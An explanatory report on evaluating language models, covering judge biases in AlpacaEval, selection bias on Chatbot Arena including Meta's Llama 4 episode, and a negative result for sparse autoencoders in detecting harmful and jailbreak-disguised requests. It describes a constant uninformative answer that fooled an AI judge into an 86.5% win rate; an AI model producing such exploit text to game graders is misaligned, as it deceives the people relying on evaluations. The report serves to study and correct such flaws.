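Suppose model A beats model B on two prompts out of three, B beats model C on two, and C beats A on two. With B as the reference model, A has a win rate of 67% and C has 33%. With C as the reference, A's win rate drops to 33%.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested this on AlpacaEval by using each of 20 models in turn as the reference. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 rankings. The overall win rates contained no complete circle like the one in the table, so most of the instability came from milder inconsistencies. Xu and colleagues recommend comparing every model with every other one, then using the Bradley–Terry statistical model to estimate a single strength for each from all the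 results. With a correction for answer length, this raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%, a modest gain that required many more comparisons.

A summary score depends on how much weight each kind of task gets. A system that wins 55% of 700 writing prompts and 20% of 100 coding prompts has a win rate of 50.6% over all 800, but 37.5% if the two tasks count equally. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks of language models and found that 61.2% measured something with several components. They recommend measuring each component separately.

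### Averages that hide rare severe failures

In the ten-prompt example, the mean at least reflects the two large losses. But both the mean and the win rate can hide rarer failures, which is a serious problem for safety evaluations. Suppose a team sends 1,000 harmful requests to two models and scores each reply for harm from 0 to 10. Model A reveals a minor detail (1 point) in 200 replies and is harmless in the rest. Model B gives complete instructions (10 points) in 10 replies, all to requests that A handled harmlessly, and is harmless in the other 990.

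| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean harm score | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Win rate for safety, ties as half | 40.5% | 59.5% |
| Replies with complete instructions | 0 | 10 |

Only Model B gives an attacker what they need, even though it looks safer on both summaries. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

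A safety team should therefore decide in advance what counts as a severe failure, then report how many occurred, with the uncertainty. Model B's 10 failures in 1,000 trials are compatible with a true rate between about 0.5% and 1.8%. Model A had no failures in 1,000 trials, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, because the upper 95% limit is roughly 3/n when n independent trials produce no failures.

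### How AlpacaEval corrected for length

The first AlpacaEval judge preferred the longer answer 68% of the time when the lengths clearly differed. Human annotators did so 64% of the time, so the benchmark's creators did not correct for length. But once developers began competing on the leaderboard, they could easily exploit this preference. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that asking GPT-4 Turbo for as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own standard answers from 50% to 64.3%, while asking it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

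Dubois and colleagues then estimated what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. They used a logistic regression, a standard way to predict a probability from several factors:

P(tested model wins) = logistic(θ + φ × tanh(d/s) + ψ × γ)

- logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability.
- θ is the general difference in quality between the tested model and the reference.
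- d is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of such differences. The tanh function levels off, so extra length matters less and less.
- φ is the strength of the judge's response to length.
- γ is the difficulty of the instruction for the reference model, and ψ is how much the tested model's chances depend on it.

Dubois and colleagues estimated γ for each instruction from all the models on the leaderboard, then θ, φ and ψ for each model separately. To get the length-controlled win rate, they removed the length term and averaged the remaining predictions over all the instructions:

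Length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of logistic(θ + ψ × γ)

For example, suppose two models are equally good (θ and ψ are zero), φ is 0.6, and the tested model's answer is one standard deviation longer. The length term is then 0.6 × tanh(1), or 0.46, which raises the tested model's chance of winning from 50% to logistic(0.46), or 61%.

The correction changed the order of the leaderboard. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose from 29.0% to 40.4%, while a version of the open model Mistral, whose answers were nearly twice as long, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, with a p-value of 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

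Length control worked much better for some models than for others. The table, calculated from the paper's results, shows how many points each model gained when the instruction changed from "concise" to "detailed".

| Model | Gain in raw win rate | Gain in length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 41.4 | 9.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10.9 | 0.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 15.2 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 13.8 | 12.2 |
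| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.4 | 6.2 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.9 | 2.3 |

Dubois and colleagues report that the variation fell from 25% to 10%, but they measure it relative to each model's win rate. The correction raised the weaker models' win rates, so the same gain in percentage points became a smaller share of the win rate. Some of the remaining gain may also reflect better answers, because a concise answer can leave out useful information.

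### A constant answer with a high score

Length control did not stop people from gaming the judge. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted the same uninformative text, written to exploit the judge, as the answer to all 805 instructions. Its length-controlled win rate was 86.5%, when the best verified result for a real model was 57.5%. Its raw win rate was 76.9%, which length control raised because the text was short.

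Since then, evaluations of leading models have shifted towards long tasks that the models carry out with software tools. Even there, headline scores may not show which model is better. The RLHF Book's lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* gives the example of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out in the same week of February 2026. Their benchmark scores were so close that people had to use both models to find out which suited them.

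AlpacaEval is still available in common evaluation software. One such toolkit, EvalScope, lists the 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo as the default judge in its documentation. It reports the raw win rate and does not support length control. Readers of a recent paper should therefore check whether its AlpacaEval win rate is raw or length-controlled.

### The "Ask Which" audit

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) examines how researchers report results from such judges. Anand fixed five search queries before reading any papers, and the searches found 628 papers from 2024 to 2026. In a random sample of 320, 227 compared systems using a language-model judge. A language model recorded what each paper disclosed, with a quotation as evidence. On a subsample of 30 papers, 88% of the model's answers matched those of a person who had not seen them.

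| What the paper disclosed | Share of 227 papers |
|---|---|
| Name of the judge model | 91.2% |
| Number of test items | 70.0% |
| Any measure of uncertainty | 45.8% |
| Exact version of the judge | 38.8% |
| Whether the evaluation was repeated | 19.8% |
| Control for the order of the answers | 15.9% |

One table caption gives the total as 92 papers, but the percentages correspond to whole numbers of papers only if the total is 227. With that total, 104 papers reported uncertainty and 45 reported whether the evaluation was repeated. Bean and colleagues found an even lower rate in their study of 445 benchmarks, where 16.0% of the papers introducing the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

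The order of the answers strongly affects win rates. In Anand's own experiment, systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answer came first. That is more than the median gain of 7.0 points in the 53 win-rate comparisons Anand found in the papers.

Anand also estimated each benchmark's resolution, the smallest difference between two systems that it can reliably distinguish from noise:

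Smallest detectable difference ≈ 1.96 × √(2V), where V = a/I + b/J + c/(I × J) + e/(I × J × R)

- I is the number of items, J the number of judges and R the number of times each judge repeats a judgement.
- a is the variance that arises because systems do better on some items than on others.
- b is the variance that arises because some judges favour some systems.
- c is the variance from particular combinations of system, item and judge.
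- e is the random variation between repeated judgements.

Adding items reduces every term except b/J. If a paper uses one judge, it cannot get below that limit however many prompts it adds.

| Benchmark | Gains found | Median gain | Smallest detectable difference, one judge | Gains above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, converted to a 0–5 scale | 17 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Win-rate benchmarks | 53 | 7.0 points | About 10 points | 16 |

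The MT-Bench result is fairly convincing because Anand measured the resolution on that same benchmark, a set of 80 conversation tasks scored by a judge. The win-rate figure is much less certain because it comes from 11 systems and four judges, and Anand applied it to papers that used other prompts, judges and opponents. The estimate of b was 0.0011, which alone puts the limit at 9.2 points. Other analyses of the same experiment gave values from 0.00034 to 0.00207, which correspond to limits of about 5 to 13 points. The median published gain of 7.0 points lies inside that range, so the number of gains above the limit could change considerably.

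The right threshold also depends on the claim. If a paper claims only that GPT-4 Turbo prefers its system's answers, differences between judges don't matter. With 805 instructions and one judge, a difference of about 5 points between two win rates would be detectable, so a 7-point gain would exceed the threshold. If the paper claims that the system's answers are better in general, it needs evidence from other judges. A gain below the threshold may still be real.

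### What to print when the summaries conflict

A report should give the primary outcome first, even if another measure looks better. The mean is a good primary outcome when the scale has a clear meaning, such as minutes saved or money lost, because large losses should count for more. A win rate may be better when judges use the scoring scale inconsistently. Anand found that judges agreed much more about which answer was better than about what score an answer deserved.

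The other summary comes next, followed by the distribution of differences and the reason why the two diverge. If the earlier example had 1,000 prompts and the mean was the primary outcome, the paper might read:

> The new system scored 0.4 points lower on average (95% interval: 0.2 to 0.6 lower), although the judge preferred it on 80% of prompts. It gained 1 point on 800 prompts and lost 6 points on the other 200, of which 180 were coding prompts.

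Readers can now see that the system may suit people who don't need it for code.

An explanation for why the two scores disagree needs its own evidence, especially when it favours the paper's own method. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) reports that its method kept its lead on the length-controlled measure, but that rival methods matched or overtook it on ordinary pairwise scores when given more training data. The paper attributes this partly to the judge's preference for longer answers. That is plausible, and readers could check it if the average answer lengths appeared next to the two scores.

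*Rotation Is Not Enough* (Yuan and Yuan, 2026) reports a similar split in a study of multiple-choice questions. Language models may change their answer when the options appear in a different order, so the study compared ways of averaging over several orders, including a new one. On all seven models, fewer answers depended on the order with the new method than with the usual one. But the new method had the highest mean accuracy on only three of the seven, and its overall accuracy gain of 0.69 points missed a significance threshold set in advance. The paper reports all of these results, but its abstract omits those on accuracy.

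A single headline number is defensible because few readers can weigh dozens of scores, and a combined score is usually less noisy than its parts. A fixed formula also stops authors from choosing their favourite benchmark after seeing the results. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes an index that combines many benchmarks and gives more weight to the most informative ones. Epoch AI says the index is meant to capture broad ability, not specific skills, and that its values are meaningful only in comparisons between models.

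A headline number is useful for a general comparison, but people choosing a model for a particular job need the separate results too. A headline number can also tempt developers to test many variants and publish only the best score. Severe failures need a separate count beside it, because higher scores for poems can offset a few responses that give complete instructions for a weapon when all the scores are averaged.

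## Llama 4 and Chatbot Arena: publishing the best of many attempts

AlpacaEval's creators checked their benchmark against Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes. Willison's *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) noted that by early 2025 the Arena was one of the most influential rankings in AI, and that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by its scores. That April, Meta promoted Llama 4 Maverick with the Arena score of a version it did not release. Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the launch. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best score will, on average, overstate its model's performance, even if every vote is genuine.

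### From votes to ratings

A visitor to the site enters a request, reads two answers, and votes for one of them or declares a tie. A plain win rate would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents, so the Arena's software estimates all the ratings together with the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two models' ratings. The software finds the set of ratings that makes the recorded votes most likely. Models with equal ratings each win half the time. A model rated 20 points higher than its opponent wins 53% of the votes, and one rated 100 points higher wins 64%. Companies and journalists often call the rating an Elo score, after the chess rating system that the site first used.

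Each rating is an estimate from a limited number of votes. Against evenly matched opponents, its standard error is about 347/√n points, where n is the number of votes. That is 10 points after about 1,200 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

### Meta's experimental version

Meta's launch post promoted Maverick "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena", the site's name at the time. The score put it second, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that Meta's materials described this version as "optimized for conversationality" and that the public could download only a different one. Meta had disclosed the substitution, but in wording most readers would overlook. Willison told The Verge, "I can't even use the model that they got a high score on."

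The site's rules did not explicitly forbid any of this. Two days after the launch, LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to suit human voters. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version tended to write longer answers with more formatting and emoticons, as The Decoder (2025) reported. It then tested the released version, which came 32nd. On Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, the released model ranked 15th of 101 at launch.

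Meta denied a further accusation that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit", as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. He said the team had raised its scores by picking different models for different benchmarks. He added that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved".

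LeCun's account and Meta's denial can both be true, because a company can pick the best-scoring version for each benchmark without training on any of the questions. Suppose one version scores 80 on maths and 60 on writing, while another scores 60 on maths and 80 on writing. A table with the better score for each benchmark shows 80 for both, although each version averages only 70.

### Counting the private tests

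The Arena did not publish a list of private tests, so Singh and colleagues had to find them. From January to March 2025, their script opened about 150 comparisons a day, 5,864 in total, and prompted the anonymous models for their identities. The site discards votes when a reply reveals a model's identity, so the questions did not affect the ratings. On the main leaderboard, the replies identified 27 private models as Meta's and 10 as Google's, and none came from an academic laboratory. The team found 16 more from Meta on a separate leaderboard for image tasks.

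Models' answers about their own origins are not fully reliable. The search also coincided with Meta's preparations for Llama 4, and other companies may test just as heavily before their launches. But the Arena's operators confirmed that they had helped Meta with tests before the launch, according to 404 Media's article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. Pre-release testing was also common. By its second anniversary, LMArena had run more than 300 pre-release tests and had evaluated just over 400 public models.

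Shivalika Singh and several co-authors work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer comparisons than its commercial rivals. They disclose this in the paper, and also that Cohere submitted its own private variants as part of the research.

### Unequal access to the votes

Private tests also give companies data, because a company that runs a model on its own servers sees every request the Arena sends it. Singh and colleagues estimated each company's share of this data from sources covering about 2 million comparisons and 243 public models. OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. By contrast, 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, shared 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%.

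LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the true figure for open models was 40.9%, not under 9%. The two sides were counting different things, and their numbers are close when the two open groups are combined, which gives 38.6%.

Recent Arena requests are useful for training because people repeat them. Of the requests that Cohere's models received from the Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To estimate the advantage of training on Arena data, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model with different amounts of it. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult requests from the Arena, using GPT-4o to compare each answer with one from Llama 3.1 8B.

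| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The abstract presents the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of up to 112%. LMArena replied that a fixed benchmark with an AI judge does not show what would happen with human voters. That objection is fair because, although ArenaHard ranks models in nearly the same order as the Arena, a model trained on Arena data could still gain more on one than on the other. The team also trained each version only once. Even so, the experiment is a good warning about training for a particular test, because the same data did not improve results on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam.

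### How much luck adds

Suppose a company submits N equally good variants, each with the true rating μ. The measured rating of each is μ + s × Z, where s is the standard error and Z is an independent draw from the standard normal distribution. The highest measured rating is μ plus s times the largest of the N draws, so the published score is too high by an average of

expected inflation = s × E[max(Z₁, …, Z_N)]

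The largest draw falls below a value x only if all N draws do. The probability of that is Φ(x)^N, where Φ(x) is the chance that one draw falls below x. This distribution gives the average of the largest draw, which is zero for a single variant and rises as variants are added, quickly at first and then more slowly.

| Variants tested | Expected largest draw | Inflation if s = 10 (about 1,200 votes each) | Inflation if s = 6.3 (3,000 votes each) |
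|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 8 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 | 14 |

With 27 variants and a standard error of 10 points, luck alone adds about 20 points to the best score. An ordinary confidence interval does not correct for this. The chance that the whole 95% interval lies above the true rating rises from 2.5% for a single attempt to about 50% for the best of 27.

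Singh and colleagues approximate the expected largest draw as √(2 ln N), which is too high when N is this small. For 27 variants, it gives 2.57, which overstates the inflation by more than a quarter.

They also tried the strategy on the live site. Two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model, scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena pointed out that the confidence intervals overlapped and that the first version of the paper had left them out. The revised version includes intervals of roughly ±20 points, which imply a standard error of about 10. LMArena is right that the gap was ordinary noise, but a company that can choose which score to publish benefits from that noise.

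### How much of the gain is real

Variants usually differ in quality, so part of the gain from choosing the best one is genuine. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of t, the best measured rating will exceed the variants' average by

√(t² + s²) × E[max(Z₁, …, Z_N)]

and a share t²/(t² + s²) of that lead will be real, assuming normal distributions. With t = 20, s = 10 and 27 variants, the lead is about 45 points, of which 36 are real and 9 are luck.

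Much of the dispute was about this distinction. In a simulation in the paper's first version, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a response from the Arena's side, objected that the simulation did not use the Bradley–Terry model, that its result depended entirely on an arbitrary spread of scores, and that it mixed real differences with noise. LMArena estimated the effect of luck at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would fade as new votes came in.

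Singh and colleagues revised the paper in May 2025. The new simulation uses the Bradley–Terry model and shows a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants of differing quality, although a summary box still has the old figure. A new appendix covers identical variants. For 50 of them with 3,000 votes each, its formula gives a gain of 17.7 points, and the exact calculation gives 14, close to LMArena's 11.

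So luck probably added about 10 to 20 points, and the larger figures mostly reflect real differences between variants. A second live test is consistent with this. Two versions of Aya Vision 32B that had both done well in Cohere's internal tests scored 1,097 and 1,059, a gap slightly more than twice its standard error.

LMArena sees no harm in a company choosing its best variant if the gains are real, because "a good benchmark should help people find the best model". That defence holds only if the company releases the variant it chose, which Meta did not do. It also assumes that the variants Arena voters prefer will be useful to other users. A rival that submits only one variant has no chance to pick the best of several, so the ranking partly reflects how many variants each company tested.

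The operators also rejected the charge of favouritism. They said that any company could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. In response to the paper's claim of an "unstated policy", they cited rules published in March 2024 by LMSYS (2024), the group that started the site. But in the same reply LMArena promised to state explicitly that companies may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier rules were unclear on this.

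### What the Arena changed

By December 2025, if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena labelled the released model's score "provisional" until it had collected 2,000 votes after release. The site has since been renamed Arena, and its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, applies a similar label to every model that was first tested anonymously, but no longer specifies the number of votes.

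A company that wants a leaderboard score before releasing its model must now confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. This rule, which directly addresses what Meta did, was already in an earlier edition of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, in April 2026.

The rules on fresh votes remove only part of the inflation if the site adds the new votes to the old ones. With 3,000 votes from before the launch and 2,000 from after it, three-fifths of the inflation would remain. For 27 equally good variants, it would fall from about 13 points to 8. A rating based only on the new votes would have no selection bias.

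Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every variant's score and to limit how many variants a company can test at a time, for example to three. With a standard error of 10 points, a limit of three would reduce the inflation from 20 points to 8. Arena still lets companies test many variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant before its test is complete. Its policy doesn't require them to publish the number of attempts.

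### The same selection in a safety paper

A safety team can produce the same inflation without a leaderboard. Suppose the invented safeguard from the start of this report truly complies with 6% of harmful requests, just above the gate of 5%. In a test with 500 requests, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, so a single test has a 20% chance of showing 5% or less. If the team trains the safeguard with five seeds, all equally good, and reports only the lowest result, the chance of appearing to pass rises to 67%.

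The team might also try three judges and three wordings of the system prompt, which makes 27 combinations with the three seeds. If their errors were independent, the lowest compliance rate would average about 3.9%. In practice the errors are correlated, because the team reuses the same requests and several judges may score the same answers. If every pair of results has a correlation of ρ, the gap between the average lowest rate and the true rate is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, the lowest rate would average about 4.5%, which still passes the gate.

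Picking the best seed may bring a real improvement, because each seed produces a model that the team can release. But it does not make the training method better, and another group that uses the method should expect the results of an average seed. Choosing a lenient judge or an easy test set makes the safeguard look better without improving it. Collecting more data with the same judge or from the same test set would not correct either problem.

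### What to disclose

A paper that reports the best of several attempts should include:

- **The number of attempts.** This covers every combination that the team scored on the reported test, including abandoned ones. Readers can use it to estimate the inflation.
- **The selection rule.** Readers need to know whether the team fixed its choice beforehand, chose on separate data, or took the best result on the test itself.
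- **All the scores.** Their average is the better guide to the method, and their spread shows how much the choice could matter.
- **A fresh measurement of the chosen variant.** The team should use new test items, with the judge and prompt fixed in advance, and report this result as the headline.

The first three let readers judge how far to discount a score, while the fourth replaces it with one that is free of selection bias. For the safeguard, the paper might read:

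> We trained the safeguard with five seeds and kept the one with the lowest compliance rate on 500 requests. The five rates were 4.8%, 5.6%, 6.0%, 6.4% and 7.2%. On 1,000 new requests, the chosen model complied with 59 (5.9%; 95% interval: 4.4% to 7.4%), which is above our gate of 5%.

Companies may not want to reveal details of unreleased models, but they can publish how many variants they tested and the scores without saying what each variant was. A team that cannot get new test items can split its existing set at random before it starts, choose a variant using one half and report that variant's result on the other. This makes the confidence interval about 40% wider than the full set would give. The team can use the reserved half this way only once. If the result is disappointing and the team goes back to choose another variant, it has to count that test as one more attempt.

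## Sparse autoencoders: a negative result about an interpretability method

A team at Google DeepMind had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a tool for finding concepts inside a language model. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on that team reported in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* that a much simpler tool was better at detecting harmful requests. Other researchers disputed what the result meant, and later studies supported some of the conclusions drawn from it and weakened others.

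### Linear probes and sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model. A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, uses 2,304 numbers per token. A single number rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise, because the model spreads each concept over many numbers.

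A linear probe looks for one known concept. Researchers collect examples with and without the concept, such as harmful and harmless requests, and record the activations x for each. They then train a classifier that computes

score = w · x + b

where w contains one weight for each activation and b is a constant. A high score means that the concept is probably present. Probes are cheap to train and run, but they need labelled examples, so researchers must already know what they are looking for.

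A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small neural network that converts the activations into a much longer list of numbers, called features, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from them:

features: z = σ(x × W_enc + b_enc)

reconstruction: x̂ = z × W_dec + b_dec

- W_enc and b_enc (the encoder) and W_dec and b_dec (the decoder) are numbers that the network learns.
- σ is a function that sets weak features to zero.
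- Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero features), so the network must rebuild the activations accurately from only a few features. λ sets how heavily each extra feature counts.

For example, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) converted Gemma's 2,304 numbers into 73,728 features, with about 160 active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one recognisable concept.

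Safety researchers were interested because such a list might include concepts that nobody had thought to look for, like an intention to deceive the user. Some hoped for a complete inventory of a model's concepts. In 2024 Anthropic showed that amplifying a feature related to the Golden Gate Bridge could make Claude mention the bridge in every reply. Many research groups took up the method, and the interpretability team at Google DeepMind named scaling SAEs to larger models as one of its two main goals.

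But nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check the features against, so researchers often measured progress by proxies. One was reconstruction error, the difference between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. Another was an automated interpretability score, for which one language model describes a feature from texts that activate it, and a second model uses the description to predict which other texts will. An SAE could do well on both and still not help with a practical problem.

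### Google DeepMind's test

Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with hard safety problems, they should already be useful on a task that is easier to measure. They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, a larger model in the same family. Some requests were disguised with a jailbreak, wording meant to get past a model's safety training. They counted a request as harmful whether or not the model refused it.

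The team built its training data from harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety benchmark, and harmless ones in Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. It added four jailbreaks and turned some harmful-looking requests into harmless tasks, for example by asking how many words the text contained. This gave 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples of the same kinds. Another 3,850 examples from other collections tested performance "out of distribution", meaning on data unlike the training data. These included two new jailbreaks and two new harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals.

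The team compared an ordinary linear probe with sparse probes, which use only one or a few SAE features. They expected the linear probe to do at least as well on familiar kinds of requests, because it was trained directly on labelled activations. But they expected the sparse probes to do better on unfamiliar kinds, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

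The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1.

| Probe | Familiar kinds of requests | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One SAE feature | Much worse, even on the training data | Below the linear probe, though the best one came close in some cases |
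| Up to 50 SAE features | Nearly perfect with enough features | Below the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | Lower by about 0.002 | Lower by 0.048 |

The last row tests whether the SAE keeps the information that a probe needs. On unfamiliar requests, a loss of 0.048 means the share of wrongly ranked pairs rises from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20. The SAE therefore discarded relevant information, although the loss was barely noticeable on familiar requests.

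The sparse autoencoders did help reveal a flaw in the data. In an early version, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. The team looked at the examples and realised that only the harmless collection contained questions. It also found other accidental differences in formatting, and removed them before running the final comparison.

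This cleaning probably helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have relied on question marks and done worse on new data. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the cleaning "slightly stacks the deck against SAEs", but add that they might have found the flaws without SAEs, given more time. If they had reported only the final scores, readers would not have known that SAEs contributed to the winning probe's result.

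### How the team reported the failure

The post gives the prediction, the reasons for it and the opposite result. This is less reliable than preregistration, because readers have only the team's word for what it had expected. But researchers have little reason to invent a prediction that turned out wrong, and stating it makes the result more informative, because readers learn that the SAEs failed where their supporters had expected an advantage.

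The team also tried to improve its original SAEs, which had been trained on general text and so might have missed concepts specific to chat. It trained new SAEs on chat data and also trained the existing ones further on it. According to the post's summary, the further training closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. Several other variations made no clear difference, though Smith and colleagues say their set-up may have been too noisy to detect one.

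The SAEs still lost after this extra tuning, which made the negative result more convincing. A win would have needed confirmation on new test data.

The post's title mentions both a negative result and a decision to do less SAE research, but the result was only one reason for the decision. Smith and colleagues called their probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own", and also cited other groups' failures, known defects of SAEs and the shortage of convincing successes. They expected SAEs to remain useful in some situations, particularly for exploring unexplained behaviour in a model. They also discussed a contrary result from Anthropic, where SAE probes had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology, and said their own results did not settle how SAEs would do on all unfamiliar data.

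The summary is less careful than the body in places. It calls the sparse probes "distinctly worse" out of distribution, while the body says "generally a small gap remains" with five or more features. Both could fit the same data, because a drop from 0.999 to 0.98 looks small on a chart but means 20 times as many wrongly ranked pairs. The post shows these scores in charts, but a table with confidence intervals would have let readers judge the gap.

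The test also could not have shown that SAEs were usefully better, only that they were worse, because the linear probe baseline scored 0.999 and no competitor could beat it by more than 0.001. The team could not have known this beforehand, but a harder task would have tested its prediction more fairly. The high score is still good news for anyone who needs to detect harmful requests with little compute, and the post recommends linear probes for that purpose.

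### What the test measured, according to Marks and Nanda

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, welcomed the experiment but thought it was wrong to attribute the negative result to SAEs. Even if an SAE perfectly separated a model's activations into concepts that people can understand, with nothing missing, a sparse probe might still do no better than a linear one on new data. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. If they don't, that would be a limitation of interpretability in general, in a setting where he saw little reason to expect it to help.

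Neel Nanda, one of the post's co-authors, replied that the probing result was only one of several reasons the team changed its mind, and that team members disagreed about how much weight it deserved. He still thought it counted against SAEs, because if people justify SAEs by their usefulness, SAEs should help with important tasks such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been content with a score slightly below the linear probe's, but he thought the gap was large enough to imply that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either because they were poor SAEs or because the model has no single concept of harmful intent.

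Marks is right about the sparse probes. Their failure has several possible explanations, and the post lists some that would apply even to a perfect SAE. His objection is weaker against the test on reconstructed activations. That probe could use all the information the SAE preserved, so its lower score is evidence about SAEs in particular.

Marks also argued that when a simple baseline matches an interpretability method, the method's earlier success becomes less impressive, and fewer tasks turn out to need interpretability than people thought. The second conclusion depends on the baseline. If another interpretability method outperforms SAEs, the result counts only against SAEs. Marks does not count a linear probe as interpretability when researchers use it only to classify, so if the probe outperforms SAEs, he would treat that as evidence that the task did not need interpretability.

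Marks proposed a fairer test, in which a person inspects the features and removes those that should not affect the decision. He and his collaborators had done this with a classifier that guessed people's occupations from their biographies, removing features related to gender without needing data labelled by gender. Later work found that deleting gendered words also worked well on the same task. Marks accepted that the task was easier than he had thought, but he still expected the approach to help where no such shortcut exists.

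The discussion also brought the two sides closer. A co-author of the post described SAEs as a useful way to make partial sense of activations, similar to clustering methods, and no longer as a way to find the model's "true" concepts. Marks largely agreed. He had never needed a complete inventory of concepts, but he conceded that people whose hopes depended on one had good reason to change their minds.

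### Gains that disappeared against stronger baselines

Harmful intent is only one concept, and SAEs might have been unlucky with it. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested 113 classification tasks, from judging whether a headline came from a newspaper's front page to judging whether one statement follows from another. They asked how much SAE probes would add for someone who already had the usual methods:

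1. Train five ordinary methods, including a linear probe, on the activations. Choose the best on validation data and record its score on test data.
2. Add SAE probes to the set of candidates and repeat the procedure.
3. Subtract the first test score from the second.

The team created conditions in which ordinary probes perform poorly. It used very few training examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, mislabeled up to half the examples, or took the test data from a different source than the training data. SAE probes sometimes won on individual datasets, but adding them to the available methods did not consistently improve results under any of these conditions.

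Kantamneni and Engels wrote in an accompanying post that they had wanted SAEs to perform better, and that several promising results disappeared when they improved the comparison. SAE probes first seemed to do better on very noisy data, but only because the researchers had picked the best method by its test score. When they chose by validation score instead, they could no longer reliably identify the better method.

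Another apparent success came mostly from giving the SAE probes more of the text than the baseline. When both methods used only a text's last token, SAE probes won 2.2% of the comparisons. They won 19.6% when they could use every token and the baseline still used only the last. The team then built a baseline that could also use every token, and the SAE probes' share of wins dropped to 8.7%, erasing nearly two-thirds of the gain.

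SAEs also revealed flaws in datasets, as they had at Google DeepMind. In a dataset of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, one SAE feature picked out mislabelled sentences. The team could find the same problems with ordinary probes by analysing the probes in the right way, but existing software made the work much easier with SAEs. Comparing classification accuracy does not measure this practical advantage.

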